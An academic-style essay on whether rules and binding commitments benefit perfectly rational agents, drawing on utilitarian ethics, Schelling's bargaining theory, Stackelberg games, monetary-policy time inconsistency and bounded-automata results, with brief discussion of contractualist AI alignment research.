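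David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and truthfulness* (1972) that Hodgson tacitly assumes his utilitarians can reason only from what he puts in the example. But utilitarians can also know other facts. If the resident and visitor both know that people in the city have usually told the truth about trains, each can expect this to continue. The resident then has an ordinary act-utilitarian reason to be truthful.

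This is a strong reply for people who share a past. It is less clear that the past is any guide if they have only just become perfect utilitarians, since their earlier honesty may have depended on moral rules they no longer accept. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter that discusses Hodgson and Lewis, argues that there is no consistent way to describe an ideal act-utilitarian society whose members all know what their society is like.

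Peter Singer's reply, also from 1972, tries to show how trust could begin without a history. He points out that a question usually has many false answers but only one true one. Suppose the visitor asks which of ten platforms her train leaves from, and she is as likely to believe the answer as not. If she doesn't believe it, she picks one of the other nine at random. A true answer gets her to the right platform half the time. A false answer gets her there only if she disbelieves it and then guesses correctly, which happens about 6% of the time (½ × ⅑). The resident should therefore tell her the truth, and since she can work this out too, she should believe him.

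The trick fails for yes-or-no questions. If the visitor disbelieves a false "no", she gets the right answer, so truth and falsehood each succeed half the time. Singer suggests rephrasing such questions to allow more answers. But according to the handout, both people may be able to ignore the extra answers. For example, asking whether there is a late train *and* the moon is made of cheese creates more ways to speak falsely, but nobody will act on the part about the moon.

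Singer also argues that truthfulness and promising are so useful that perfect utilitarians would have a reason to support them. Hodgson answers that people could form the necessary habits only by resolving not to apply act-utilitarianism to telling the truth and keeping promises, which would mean partly giving it up. This doesn't seem right for truthfulness. The resident needs the visitor to expect the truth, but once she does, telling it is the best act. He can check this on every occasion, so he doesn't need a habit that overrides his judgement.

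Promises are a harder case. According to Singer, a perfect utilitarian who promises to do something is truthfully predicting that he will do it, unless it turns out to be worse than the alternatives. The handout expresses doubt that this would be as useful as ordinary promising, where people are expected to keep their word even if breaking it would be a bit better. That doubt is reasonable for people who can't foresee the future. If everyone were perfectly informed, the prediction would be certain and the listener could rely on it completely, though she might not like what he was going to do.

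### Both push, or neither

Doing the most good as an individual can also leave a group worse off in situations where nobody needs to speak. The standard example comes from Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two people, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or leave it alone. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Both want the result to be worth as much as possible.

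Suppose neither pushes. Given that Poof isn't pushing, Whiff can get 6 by leaving her button alone or 0 by pushing it, so she is right not to push. The same is true of Poof. Each has done the best thing available given what the other does, but together they get 4 less than they could have. More knowledge of each other's behaviour wouldn't help, because if Whiff knows for certain that Poof won't push, she has even better reason not to.

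Suppose Whiff is unsure what Poof will do and thinks the chance that Poof pushes is *q*. For her, pushing has an expected value of 10*q* and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *q*), so she should push when *q* is above 0.375. Poof faces the same calculation. Both can calculate perfectly and still get 6 if each starts out expecting the other not to push.

Regan distinguishes two questions that he thinks writers on utilitarianism usually treat as one. The first is whether the group is sure to get the best result if everyone follows act-utilitarianism successfully. The second is whether the best result is compatible with everyone following it. Here the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second is yes, because if both push, neither can improve the result by changing her own choice. The best result is also compatible with act-utilitarianism whenever people rank outcomes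 identically, since nobody can then improve on it by switching.

In *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö says the strongest argument for rule-utilitarianism is based on cases where act-utilitarians get a poor joint result. If Whiff and Poof both followed a rule of pushing, they would get 10. But if only Whiff follows it, they get 0, when Whiff could have secured 6 by watching what Poof did and not pushing either.

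Regan's alternative is "co-operative utilitarianism". Each person first identifies who else is willing and able to co-operate in producing the best results, then does her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If Whiff and Poof are both co-operators, they both push their buttons. If Poof is not a co-operator and won't push, Whiff doesn't push either. Regan claims to prove that no traditional utilitarian theory, including rule-utilitarianism, can have all the properties we would want, because each requires certain acts but no particular way of deciding what to do.

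Regan's method may look circular, since Whiff has to know whether Poof is co-operating, and that may depend on whether Poof thinks Whiff is. Regan devotes two difficult chapters to showing that it isn't circular. A simpler solution is for Whiff and Poof to talk. Each wants to push if the other will, so neither has any reason to mislead the other or to back out afterwards.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, suggested another way out, in a passage that *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation* quotes. He thought that an enlightened utilitarian living among others could not justify a lie while admitting that it would be bad for similar people to lie in similar circumstances. He would have no grounds for thinking that they would act differently from him. If Whiff reasons like this about Poof, she expects him to choose as she does, so she is choosing between 10 and 6, and she pushes. But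 she has to treat her own choice as evidence of his, while ordinary act-utilitarian reasoning holds his choice fixed.

None of these solutions requires a rule that overrides judgement. Whiff needs a way to settle on the same plan as Poof, and once she has one, pushing is the best thing she can do. So Regan's case supports better coordination but not a committed policy, which would matter only if Whiff had to keep pushing when another option looked better. The case is still a problem for the strict compensation view if conventions count as commitments, since perfect calculators might need a convention to choose between two good equilibria.

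### When people want different things

Hare's archangel is alone, and Hodgson's and Regan's agents all want the same thing. But a perfectly rational, perfectly informed person might care more about her own life than about a stranger's. The economist John Harsanyi's argument for rule-utilitarianism matters most in a society of people like her.

In papers from 1977 onwards, Harsanyi argued that act-utilitarians take other people's behaviour as given, whereas rule-utilitarians choose a code for everyone and count the effects of people knowing about it. If people know that others will keep promises and respect property, they feel more secure and have more reason to work, save and make agreements. A society that allows people to break a promise whenever that would do slightly more good loses some of this security and incentive.

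In a made-up example, Ann, who cares about her own welfare, is deciding whether to lend money to Ben, a perfect act-utilitarian. If she lends it and he repays her, she gains 2 and he gains 4, for a total of 6. If he doesn't repay her, she loses 3 and he gains 10, for a total of 7. If she doesn't lend it, both get 0. Ann works out that Ben would keep the money because that gives the higher total, so she doesn't lend it, and the total is 0.

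If Ben were bound by a rule of repaying loans, and Ann knew it, she would lend to him and total welfare would be 6. Following the rule lowers total welfare by 1 when the time comes to repay, but without the rule there would be no loan, even though nobody has miscalculated or lacked information. Ben is a bad risk because he is impartial, not because he is selfish. This seems to be the real answer to the charge of rule worship, at least as far as the value of the rule is concerned, because the rule does most of its good before Ben has to follow it.

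Now suppose Ann is an impartial act-utilitarian too. She will lend the money *because* Ben will keep it, and the total will be 7. A rule requiring him to repay would reduce the total by 1. So in the earlier case, the rule is valuable because Ann and Ben want different things, regardless of their computing power. The case for a government rule against bailing out flood victims works the same way.

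An act-utilitarian might reply that Ben should count the harm to his reputation, since keeping the money may make people less likely to lend to him again. With a single future loan worth 6 at stake, he should repay if keeping the money would raise the chance of losing that loan by more than one in six. This is a good reply for people who deal with each other often and can see what happened last time. It doesn't help with a last loan, or when nobody else will learn whether the loan was repaid. And one broken promise usually does very little damage to promising in general, as the MIT handout says in reply to Singer.

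Ben would benefit from being bound to repay, but the example doesn't show that he can bind himself. When the loan falls due, Ann has already lent the money, so by his own standards he should keep it. He needs either a binding device or a committed policy that Ann can recognise. Perfect reasoning doesn't obviously provide either, and if Ann also reasons perfectly, she won't believe a bluff.

### Rules as cheap agreements

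A recent theory in psychology defends a version of the compensation view for people with different interests. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that moral thinking approximates the agreements that rational bargainers would reach. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate over that particular case. This is usually impractical, so people take shortcuts, such as imagining what the others would agree to or applying a rule that replaces many similar negotiations.

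The ideal differs from the archangel's. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. An archangel who maximised total money would give all ten to the second person, for a total of $20, but the first person would not agree to that. The paper instead uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest *product* of gains. If the first person gets *x* tokens, the product is *x* × 2(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 5. Each person therefore gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second.

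On this theory, a good rule is specific enough to be accurate and general enough to use often. A rule against stealing from a woman in a floral dress at one café on one day would never be wrong, but it would save no effort. "Don't do anything!" covers every case but is wrong whenever somebody ought to act. Rules between these extremes are worth having if they are easy enough to apply, and used often enough, to make up for the errors they cause.

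Some evidence suggests that people can judge an act by the agreement behind a rule rather than by the rule itself. In one experiment, participants judged someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of contact. They found it acceptable to take the money if the neighbour got a large enough share that he would probably have agreed. A model of imagined bargaining fitted their judgements better than one based on rules or on welfare. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes up this idea as a step towards a probabilistic model of such judgements.

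Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, apply the theory to AI systems and write the trade-off as a formula. The agent chooses whichever method of deciding has the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of the method).

For example, suppose that following a rule gives two people gains of 3 each, for a product of 9, minus 1 for the effort it takes. Simulating a negotiation gives them 4 and 3, for a product of 12, minus 5 for effort. The rule scores 8 and the negotiation 7, so the rule is better. If both deductions fall to a tenth, the negotiation is better, scoring 11.5 to the rule's 8.9. As thinking takes less effort, the agent should use rules less. However, the deductions in the paper also cover the effort of getting information from other people, which wouldn't fall just because the agent thought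 faster.

The researchers tested the idea by giving language models 120 easy and 120 hard cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague is unreachable. In the hard cases, everyone would benefit if the agent broke a common rule. Models told to follow rules used few words and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but used the most words. When a model first had to choose between the two methods, its accuracy and word count fell in between, and the smallest model benefited most from this prompt.

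The experiment shows that models can trade effort against accuracy when asked to. It is weaker evidence about the value of rules, because the researchers used the bargaining ideal to write the correct answers themselves. Each case also stood alone, so nobody in it could learn how the model tended to behave and adjust their own behavior in response. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected the benefit that Ann gets from knowing that Ben repays his loans.

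In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules because rules don't cover every situation. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Its reasons for firm rules include the severity of some errors, doubts about how robust the model's judgement is, and the incentive people would have to manipulate a model without firm commitments. Only the last is about how others respond, and even that depends partly on the model's limits, since nobody could argue a perfect reasoner into a mistake, though they might still be able to threaten one.

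Rules do more than save effort, and Levine, Chater and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Rules also help people communicate and coordinate. They make it easier to know whom to trust, because it is easier to see whether someone has followed a rule than how much weight she gave to other people's welfare. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), one of several published commentaries, suggests that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier question the bargaining ideal and compare it with consequentialist alternatives.

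The ideal itself includes a commitment. Levine, Chater and colleagues assume that people can walk away before they reach an agreement, but that neither side can back out alone afterwards. If Ann and Ben bargained with unlimited time and processing power, they would agree that he should repay the loan, since otherwise she would be worse off than if she had never met him. They would not need a general rule about loans to agree on this. But Ann would still have to hand over the money first, and keeping it would still be best by Ben's standards, so the agreement would be worth nothing to her unless something held him to it.

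## Game-theoretic proofs that binding oneself pays even when thinking is free

Ben would be better off if he could show Ann, before she decided whether to lend him the money, that he had given up the option of keeping it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, generalized this point to bargaining and war. A player can gain by removing some of his own options because the other player, though still free to choose as she likes, bases her choice on how she expects him to respond.

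Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) had already described a man who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He can say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth. Once he shows the seller the bet, she can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

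Without deceiving anyone, the buyer has gained by making some of his possible outcomes worse and none of them better. Schelling adds that intelligence isn't always an advantage in bargaining, since a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as stubborn as someone who really is.

### Moving first, threatening and promising

The house buyer's bet in effect gives him the first move, because it fixes what he will do before the seller chooses. A threat instead fixes how someone will *react*. Schelling uses the word only for a reaction that the person would rather not carry out when the time comes. A man may threaten to blow up himself and his companion unless she closes the window, but she knows he won't do it if he still has a choice. Schelling calls it a warning when you tell a trespasser that you will call the police, because you would want to call them anyway.

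Schelling argues that a threat need not hurt the listener more than the speaker to work. If the companion believes that the man has to carry out his threat, she compares closing the window with being blown up, and his losses don't affect her choice. If she doesn't believe him, the size of the threat makes no difference.

A promise also commits someone to a reaction, but one that the other person welcomes. Ben needs to make Ann a promise. In another of Schelling's examples, the witness to a crime needs to promise the criminal that he will keep quiet, because the criminal would otherwise kill him. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving first can't take the place of a promise. If one player visibly commits to cooperating, the other defects, so the first gets 0 and the second gets 3. But if the second mover can promise to cooperate if the first does, the first mover gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by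 defecting, so they both cooperate.

A threat sometimes works only when combined with a promise. In one of Schelling's games, Column chooses between A and B, and Row then replies softly or harshly. After A, a soft reply gives Row 2 and Column 5, and a harsh one gives them 1 each. After B, a soft reply gives them 4 each, and a harsh one gives Row 5 and Column nothing. Column expects a soft reply to A and a harsh one to B, so he chooses A, and Row gets 2. If Row only threatens a harsh reply to A, Column still chooses A, because he would get 1 from it and nothing from B. If she also promises a soft reply to B, he chooses B and both get 4. Row has to be bound to both replies, because once Column has chosen, she would get 5 instead of 4 by breaking the promise and 2 instead of 1 by not carrying out the threat.

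### A worked example

The benefit of binding oneself is easier to measure in a game without threats or promises. In this one, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose they choose at the same time. Row gets 1 more from Up than from Down whatever Column does, so she plays Up. Column works this out and plays Left, which gives him 1 instead of 0. This is the only equilibrium, and Row gets 2.

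Now suppose Row commits to a move first, and Column sees it before choosing. If she commits to Down, he prefers Right, and she gets 3. Down is worse for her than Up in both columns, but committing to it gains her 1.

She can do better still by committing to a lottery, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Let *p* be the probability that she plays Down. Column knows *p* but not how the lottery will turn out. He expects 1 − *p* from Left and *p* from Right, so he is willing to play Right if *p* is at least ½. Row then expects

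4(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 4 − *p*.

She wants *p* to be as small as possible without driving Column to Left. The best value is therefore ½, which gives her 3.5.

When *p* is exactly ½, Column is indifferent, and this calculation assumes that he breaks the tie in Row's favour. If he went Left, she would get only 1.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this fragility is common. When payoffs are drawn at random, the best commitment is almost always either a definite move that is stable against small changes in how the follower responds, or a lottery that isn't. In this game, though, Row can protect herself with little loss by setting *p* to 0.51, so that Column strictly prefers Right and she gets 3.49.

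Row can't get any of these gains by thinking harder. Suppose she privately decides on Down, hoping that Column will foresee it and play Right. If he does, Up will give her 4 instead of 3, so she will switch to Up. Column can see this, so he plays Left. More computing power would only make her quicker to see that Up is better and him surer that she will play it.

The payoffs subtract nothing for thinking, so *c* is zero. The benefit of commitment, *B*(0), is 1 for Down and 1.5 for the lottery, so the strict compensation view is false in this game.

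Row could commit to Down without making Up physically impossible, by posting a bond worth more than 1 that she forfeits if she plays Up. With a bond of 1.5, Up gives her 0.5 or 2.5, while Down still gives her 1 or 3. Down is now better whatever Column does, so she never forfeits the bond. Binding herself to the lottery is harder, because Column has to be able to check the odds. Row also has to accept the result, and whenever the result is Down she will wish she could play Up.

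In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. Heinrich von Stackelberg argued that a firm competing with one rival benefits if it can commit to how much it will produce, as *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) recounts. Suppose each firm can produce at no cost and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one commits to 6, the other's best reply is 3, and the leader earns 18. But once the rival has settled on 3, the leader could earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5. A rival that expected this cut would produce more than 3, so the leader benefits from committing only if it can't cut its output later.

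A more complete plan wouldn't help Row either, because a strategy isn't itself a commitment. Schelling tabulates all the strategies for a game with two moves each, in which Row can also commit before Column chooses. Row has 12 strategies and Column has 8, and discarding the inferior ones leads to the outcome where Row commits and gets 5 instead of 2. A slightly larger game can need a table with more than 10¹⁰⁰ columns. An agent with unlimited reasoning could fill it in, but "commit" is in the table only because the rules of the game allow Row to commit.

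### Inflation and the policymaker who makes no mistakes

Many economists once held something like the compensation view about policy rules. Fischer (1988) recalls that until 1977 the case for monetary rules was weakened because discretion seemed at least as good. On that view, officials with discretion could always adopt any desirable policy, so a rule could help only if they were likely to misjudge things or couldn't be trusted.

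Kydland and Prescott undermined this argument in 1977 with their work on time inconsistency. For example, a government that promises low taxes to get firms to build factories has a reason to tax the factories heavily once they exist. In a later discussion of taxation, they point out that this problem arises even without uncertainty. They also say that the best tax policy under uncertainty was too hard to compute at the time, but more computing power would solve only that separate problem.

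The problem can also arise under a good government in a united society. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, says people's complaints are easy to understand when a despot is greedy or citizens have conflicting goals. Kydland and Prescott's result was more surprising because it holds even when all households are identical.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, apply the idea to inflation. In a simple version, the policymaker wants to minimise the loss

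*L* = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. The number *a* measures how much harm inflation does. The number *b* measures the benefit of surprising people with more inflation than they expected, which may raise employment for a while.

Under discretion, the policymaker chooses π after people have formed their expectations, so she takes πᵉ as fixed. A small increase in π raises the first term at the rate *a*π and lowers the loss through the second term at the rate *b*. She stops when the two are equal, which gives

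π = *b*/*a*.

People know her incentives, so they expect exactly this. Because nobody is surprised, the second term is zero and her loss is *b*²/(2*a*).

Under a binding rule, she fixes π before people form their expectations, and they believe her. Then πᵉ equals π whatever she chooses, so the second term is zero. The loss is (*a*/2)π², which is smallest when inflation is zero.

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and inflation measured in percentage points, discretion leads to inflation of 2% and a loss of 2, while the rule gives no inflation and no loss. Merely announcing zero inflation would fail. If people believed the announcement, the policymaker's loss would be 0 if she kept her word and −2 (a net benefit) if she chose 2%. If people expected 2%, her loss would be 4 with zero inflation and 2 with 2%. So 2% inflation is better for her by 2 whether people expect zero or 2%, just as Up was better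 for Row by 1 whatever Column did.

The policymaker in this model is fully rational. She knows how the economy works and how people form their expectations, she calculates correctly, and her self-control never fails. The public is fully rational too, and Barro and Gordon stress that she can't systematically surprise people who understand her incentives.

In fact, the rule is valuable only because the public reasons well. If people naively expected zero inflation every year, she could inflate at 2% and have a loss of −2 every year, which is better than anything the rule offers. As the public gets better at predicting her, the rule changes from a handicap into an advantage. The compensation view gives no reason to expect this, since it looks only at the abilities of the person who is bound. (Whether actual central bankers want to surprise people is an empirical question. If *b* is zero, the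 rule and discretion give the same result.)

### How general is the advantage?

Commitment can also hurt. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match and loses 1 to him if they differ. If she visibly commits to heads, he shows tails and she loses 1. If they choose at the same time and each shows heads or tails with equal probability, both expect 0.

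This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Schelling observes that moving first is never an advantage in such games when the players are rational and fully informed. Row wants to keep Column guessing, whereas the house buyer wants the seller to know exactly what he will do.

Row can avoid the loss in matching pennies by committing to toss her coin fairly, since she then expects 0 whatever Column does. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a much more general result for two-player games in which each player has a finite number of moves. The leader can commit to any lottery over her moves, and the follower sees the lottery and plays a best reply. In a generic game (roughly, one without exact coincidences among the payoffs), the leader gets at least as much as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous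 game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither has a reason to disobey.

The proof relies on the fact that the leader can always commit to the strategy she would have played in her favourite equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium move is still a best reply to it. Ties complicate the proof, because the follower may have another best reply that is worse for her. In games with coincidences among the payoffs, the leader's possible payoffs may form an interval, but as a set they are still never worse than her Nash payoffs. Von Stengel concludes that "the power to commit never hurts, even when best responses are not unique".

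The theorem applies only to the leader. In the worked example, Row's lottery lowers Column's expected payoff from 1 to 0.5.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) narrows the cases where binding is indispensable. It shows that in non-degenerate games (again, roughly those without ties), if the leader's best commitment is a definite move, that move and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. Row's choice shows why. Down and Right are not an equilibrium, because she would rather play Up against Right. She can therefore improve on Down by shifting a little probability to Up while Column still replies with Right, and this is how she gets from 3 to 3.5.

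So when a definite move is the best commitment, binding picks out an equilibrium that the players could have reached anyway. It could do this for the stag hunters or for Whiff and Poof, but they could also do it by talking. Binding is harder to replace when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best, or when, as in the worked example, the leader gains from something that isn't an equilibrium.

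The theorem guarantees only that full commitment power isn't harmful. In *On the value of commitment*, Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) study how large the benefit can be. They consider commitment to a definite move and commitment to a lottery separately, then compare the two. In the worked example, committing to a definite move yields 3/2 = 1.5 times the payoff without commitment. Committing to a lottery yields 3.5/2 = 1.75 times that payoff, or about 1.17 times the payoff from the definite move.

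These ratios have no upper limit across games. Suppose Row's payoffs against Right are 1,001 and 1,000 instead of 4 and 3. Up is still better by 1, so the equilibrium still gives her 2, but committing to Down now gives her 1,000. But in matching pennies, even the best commitment gains her nothing.

Many real commitments are only partial. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) models this with a follower who can tell some of the leader's moves apart but not others. The leader's best obtainable payoff never falls when the follower can distinguish more moves, but it can jump suddenly, so a leader with nearly full commitment power may still miss most of the benefit. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* considers a leader who can commit only to staying within certain sets of actions. It finds that she may end up with less than the worst payoff she would get from simultaneous play,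 so the guarantee for full commitment doesn't extend to every form of partial commitment.

### What the follower can see

Column also has to see Row's commitment. If she binds herself to Down without his knowing, he plays Left and she gets 1, which is worse than not committing. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argues that the advantage of moving first disappears if the follower's observation of the first move is even slightly unreliable.

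Suppose Row fixes her move first, but Column misreads it 1% of the time. They can't settle on Down and Right, because if he were certain that she had played Down, he would treat any reading of "Up" as an error and play Right anyway. She could then play Up and get 4. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the one they would have reached without commitment, where she plays Up, he plays Left and she gets 2.

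Van Damme and Hurkens reply, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, that this conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. With a 1% error rate, the worked example has an equilibrium where Row plays Down 99% of the time. Column always plays Right when he reads "Down", and about 49% of the time when he reads "Up". His reading still affects what he does because there is a small chance that she has actually played Up. Row gets about 2.99, almost as much as the 3 she would get if he saw her move perfectly.

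This is a good reply, but it doesn't guarantee Row her advantage. In another equilibrium that involves randomising, she plays Up 99% of the time and gets about 2.01. Van Damme and Hurkens combine two existing theories of how players settle on one equilibrium among several, and show that the combination selects the one close to the leader's preferred outcome. Someone who rejects those theories can still doubt that players would reach that equilibrium.

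Some experimental evidence favours them over Bagwell. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's, varying the quality of the signal the second player received. Experienced players did not behave as he predicted. But people in a laboratory may not reason in the way the theory assumes, so this is better evidence about how fragile commitment is in practice than about perfect reasoners.

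A small cost of looking causes a similar problem. If Column is sure that Row has played Down, he won't pay to check, so she can play Up unobserved. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy 2013) shows that in many standard games the payoffs are the same as if the leader's move were invisible. However, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse 2024) shows that in contests where the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy, an equilibrium with randomising preserves the full value of commitment.

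These results matter for the compensation view because the *follower* bears the cost of looking at what the leader has committed to. Part of that cost may be computational, such as the effort of reading a long contract and working out what it implies. If so, making thinking easier could make commitment more valuable to the leader, because the follower would be more likely to check.

A lottery is particularly hard to observe, since Column may have to estimate the odds from Row's past moves. Suppose he watches an odd number of them and assumes that she favours whichever move he has seen more often. If her odds are exactly even, then half the time he will see more Ups than Downs and play Left. She then averages 2.5, less than the 3 she would get by committing to Down. If she plays Down 60% of the time and he has watched 25 moves, she averages about 3.1. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*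 (2019) examines games in which the follower sees a limited number of plays, which increases the leader's advantage in some games and removes it in others.

### When reputation can replace binding

A policymaker who can't bind herself may still keep inflation low if she has to deal with the same public again. Barro and Gordon give an example where concern for reputation produces a weighted average of the results under discretion and under the ideal rule.

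A version of this with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 shows how it can work. Suppose the policymaker announces an inflation rate of π\*, somewhere between 0 and 2%. If she breaks her word, people expect 2% the following year and then trust her again. By inflating at 2% this year, she reduces her loss by ½(2 − π\*)². Next year she has a loss of 2 instead of ½π\*². If she gives next year's losses a weight of δ compared with this year's, she will keep her word as long as

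½(2 − π\*)² ≤ δ(2 − ½π\*²).

This simplifies to

π\* ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9, she can credibly announce inflation of about 0.1%, and her yearly loss is less than 0.01, so a binding rule would help her very little. If δ is 0.5, the lowest rate she can credibly announce is about 0.67%. If she cares nothing about next year, it is 2%, the same as under discretion.

In this example, she can reconsider her policy every year, and keeping her word is her best option each time because breaking it would hurt her later. So even among perfect reasoners, being bound can add almost no benefit. This happens because she is patient and expects to be in office next year, and it has nothing to do with computation.

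Schelling describes several ways of using reputation like this. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private citizen, because it has to protect a reputation it will need when dealing with later accidents. Two people who will never meet again can sometimes create trust by dividing their one transaction into small steps. Ann might lend Ben the money in ten instalments and stop as soon as he misses a repayment.

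But perfect reasoners would have trouble with that arrangement, because it unravels by backward induction from the last instalment, just as cooperation does in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Reputation works best when nobody knows which dealing will be the last, or when people are unsure about each other's motives. *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro 1986) adds uncertainty about motives to the inflation model. If Ann thinks Ben might be someone who always repays, he has a reason to act like one for a while, even if he plans to keep the last instalment.

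### Where the power to bind comes from

All the proofs that binding pays assume that someone can bind herself. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) makes this explicit by requiring the leader's commitment to be absolute, with no backtracking. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, a companion to their paper on reputation, Barro and Gordon assume instead that the policymaker can't commit in advance. She has a reasonable objective and does the best she can at each moment, but without commitment, monetary growth may still be high and variable.

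The house buyer's bet shows how hard it can be to get this power. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell the house for $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave him with nothing. A rational third party would take the money, and the buyer would no longer be bound. The bet holds only if the third party is too hard to reach or has his own reason never to renegotiate, such as a reputation to protect.

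If both sides can bind themselves, each has a reason to do it first, and they may end up committed to incompatible demands. Schelling says that whether the buyer can find an effective device may depend on who he and the seller are, where they live, and what the law will enforce. A cleverer buyer might be better at finding one, and computer programs that can read each other's code might not need outside enforcement. But the proofs assume that a device is available, so they don't show that such a buyer or such programs would succeed in binding themselves.

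## How a player's abilities change its power to commit

Better reasoning can make it easier or harder for a player to commit. In some models, a player's limits serve as a commitment, so she can be worse off without them. In others, players can't rely on each other until they can read, simulate or prove things about what the other will do.

### Machines too small to count the rounds

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma ten times, with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects). By backward induction, players with unlimited reasoning defect in every round and finish with 10 each, instead of the 20 each they would get by cooperating throughout.

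Now suppose each player must let a finite automaton play for them. A finite automaton is a very simple model of a computer with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, needs only two states.

Two tit-for-tat machines cooperate throughout and get 20 each. The only way to do better against tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth round, which gives 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. An earlier defection gains 1 but loses at least as much afterwards. To defect only in the tenth round, though, a machine has to tell that round apart from the others. It sees the other player cooperate every time, so it can keep count only by moving to a new state each round, and it needs ten states. If neither machine can have more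 than nine, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself and cooperation is an equilibrium. (Defecting in every round is an equilibrium too, so the limit makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.)

Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved a much more general result. Let *T* be the number of rounds and *k* any positive whole number. If the game is long enough and both machines have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium, possibly with machines chosen at random, in which each player's average payoff per round is within 1/*k* of what full cooperation gives. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates this bound. If a million rounds is long enough for *k* = 10, the machines can have from 4 to 10⁶⁰ states, and each player averages at least 1.9 per round instead of 1.

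A machine with 10⁶⁰ states can easily count to a million, so an inability to count doesn't fully explain how such machines can cooperate. One way to sustain cooperation is to make each machine memorize a long random pattern of moves and repeat it later, with punishment for mistakes. There are about 10⁶⁰ patterns of 200 moves, so being ready for any of them can use up the states it would need for counting.

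A later theorem in the survey shows that only the smaller machine needs to be limited in this way. But the effect disappears if both machines grow exponentially with the length of the game. In the ten-round game, 1,023 states are enough to carry out any strategy, with one state for each sequence of moves the other player could have made so far. The size limit no longer restricts two machines that large, so the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round.

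These results are hard to explain on the compensation view, because they include a case where the benefit of commitment goes up as computation gets easier. Two players who cooperate through nine-state machines would gain nothing from a binding promise. If they replaced the machines with unlimited ones, they would each gain 10 from a contract that kept them cooperating. A fine of 1.5 for being the first to defect would be enough, since defecting in the last round would then bring 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating.

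But Neyman limits the number of states in the machine that carries out a player's choice, not the player's ability to reason. He assumes that players maximise their payoffs without error, so each can compare all the available machines perfectly before choosing one. A slow thinker who could still notice that the last round had arrived would get no help in committing.

### Blackmail by a simpler player

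A limit can also help one player at the other's expense. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, consider a repeated game between a player limited to using a finite automaton and an unrestricted opponent. They show that the limited player can sometimes "blackmail" the unrestricted one.

A five-state machine is enough to do this in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann's machine repeats the cycle cooperate, cooperate, defect as long as Ben cooperates. If he defects, the machine defects until he has cooperated twice in a row, then restarts the cycle. If Ben always cooperates, he averages (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.33 per round. If he always defects, he averages 1. His best way to cheat is to cooperate once, defect while the machine is still cooperating, and then cooperate for two rounds while it defects, which averages (2 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.25. So he always cooperates,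 and Ann averages about 2.33, more than the 2 she would get if both always cooperated.

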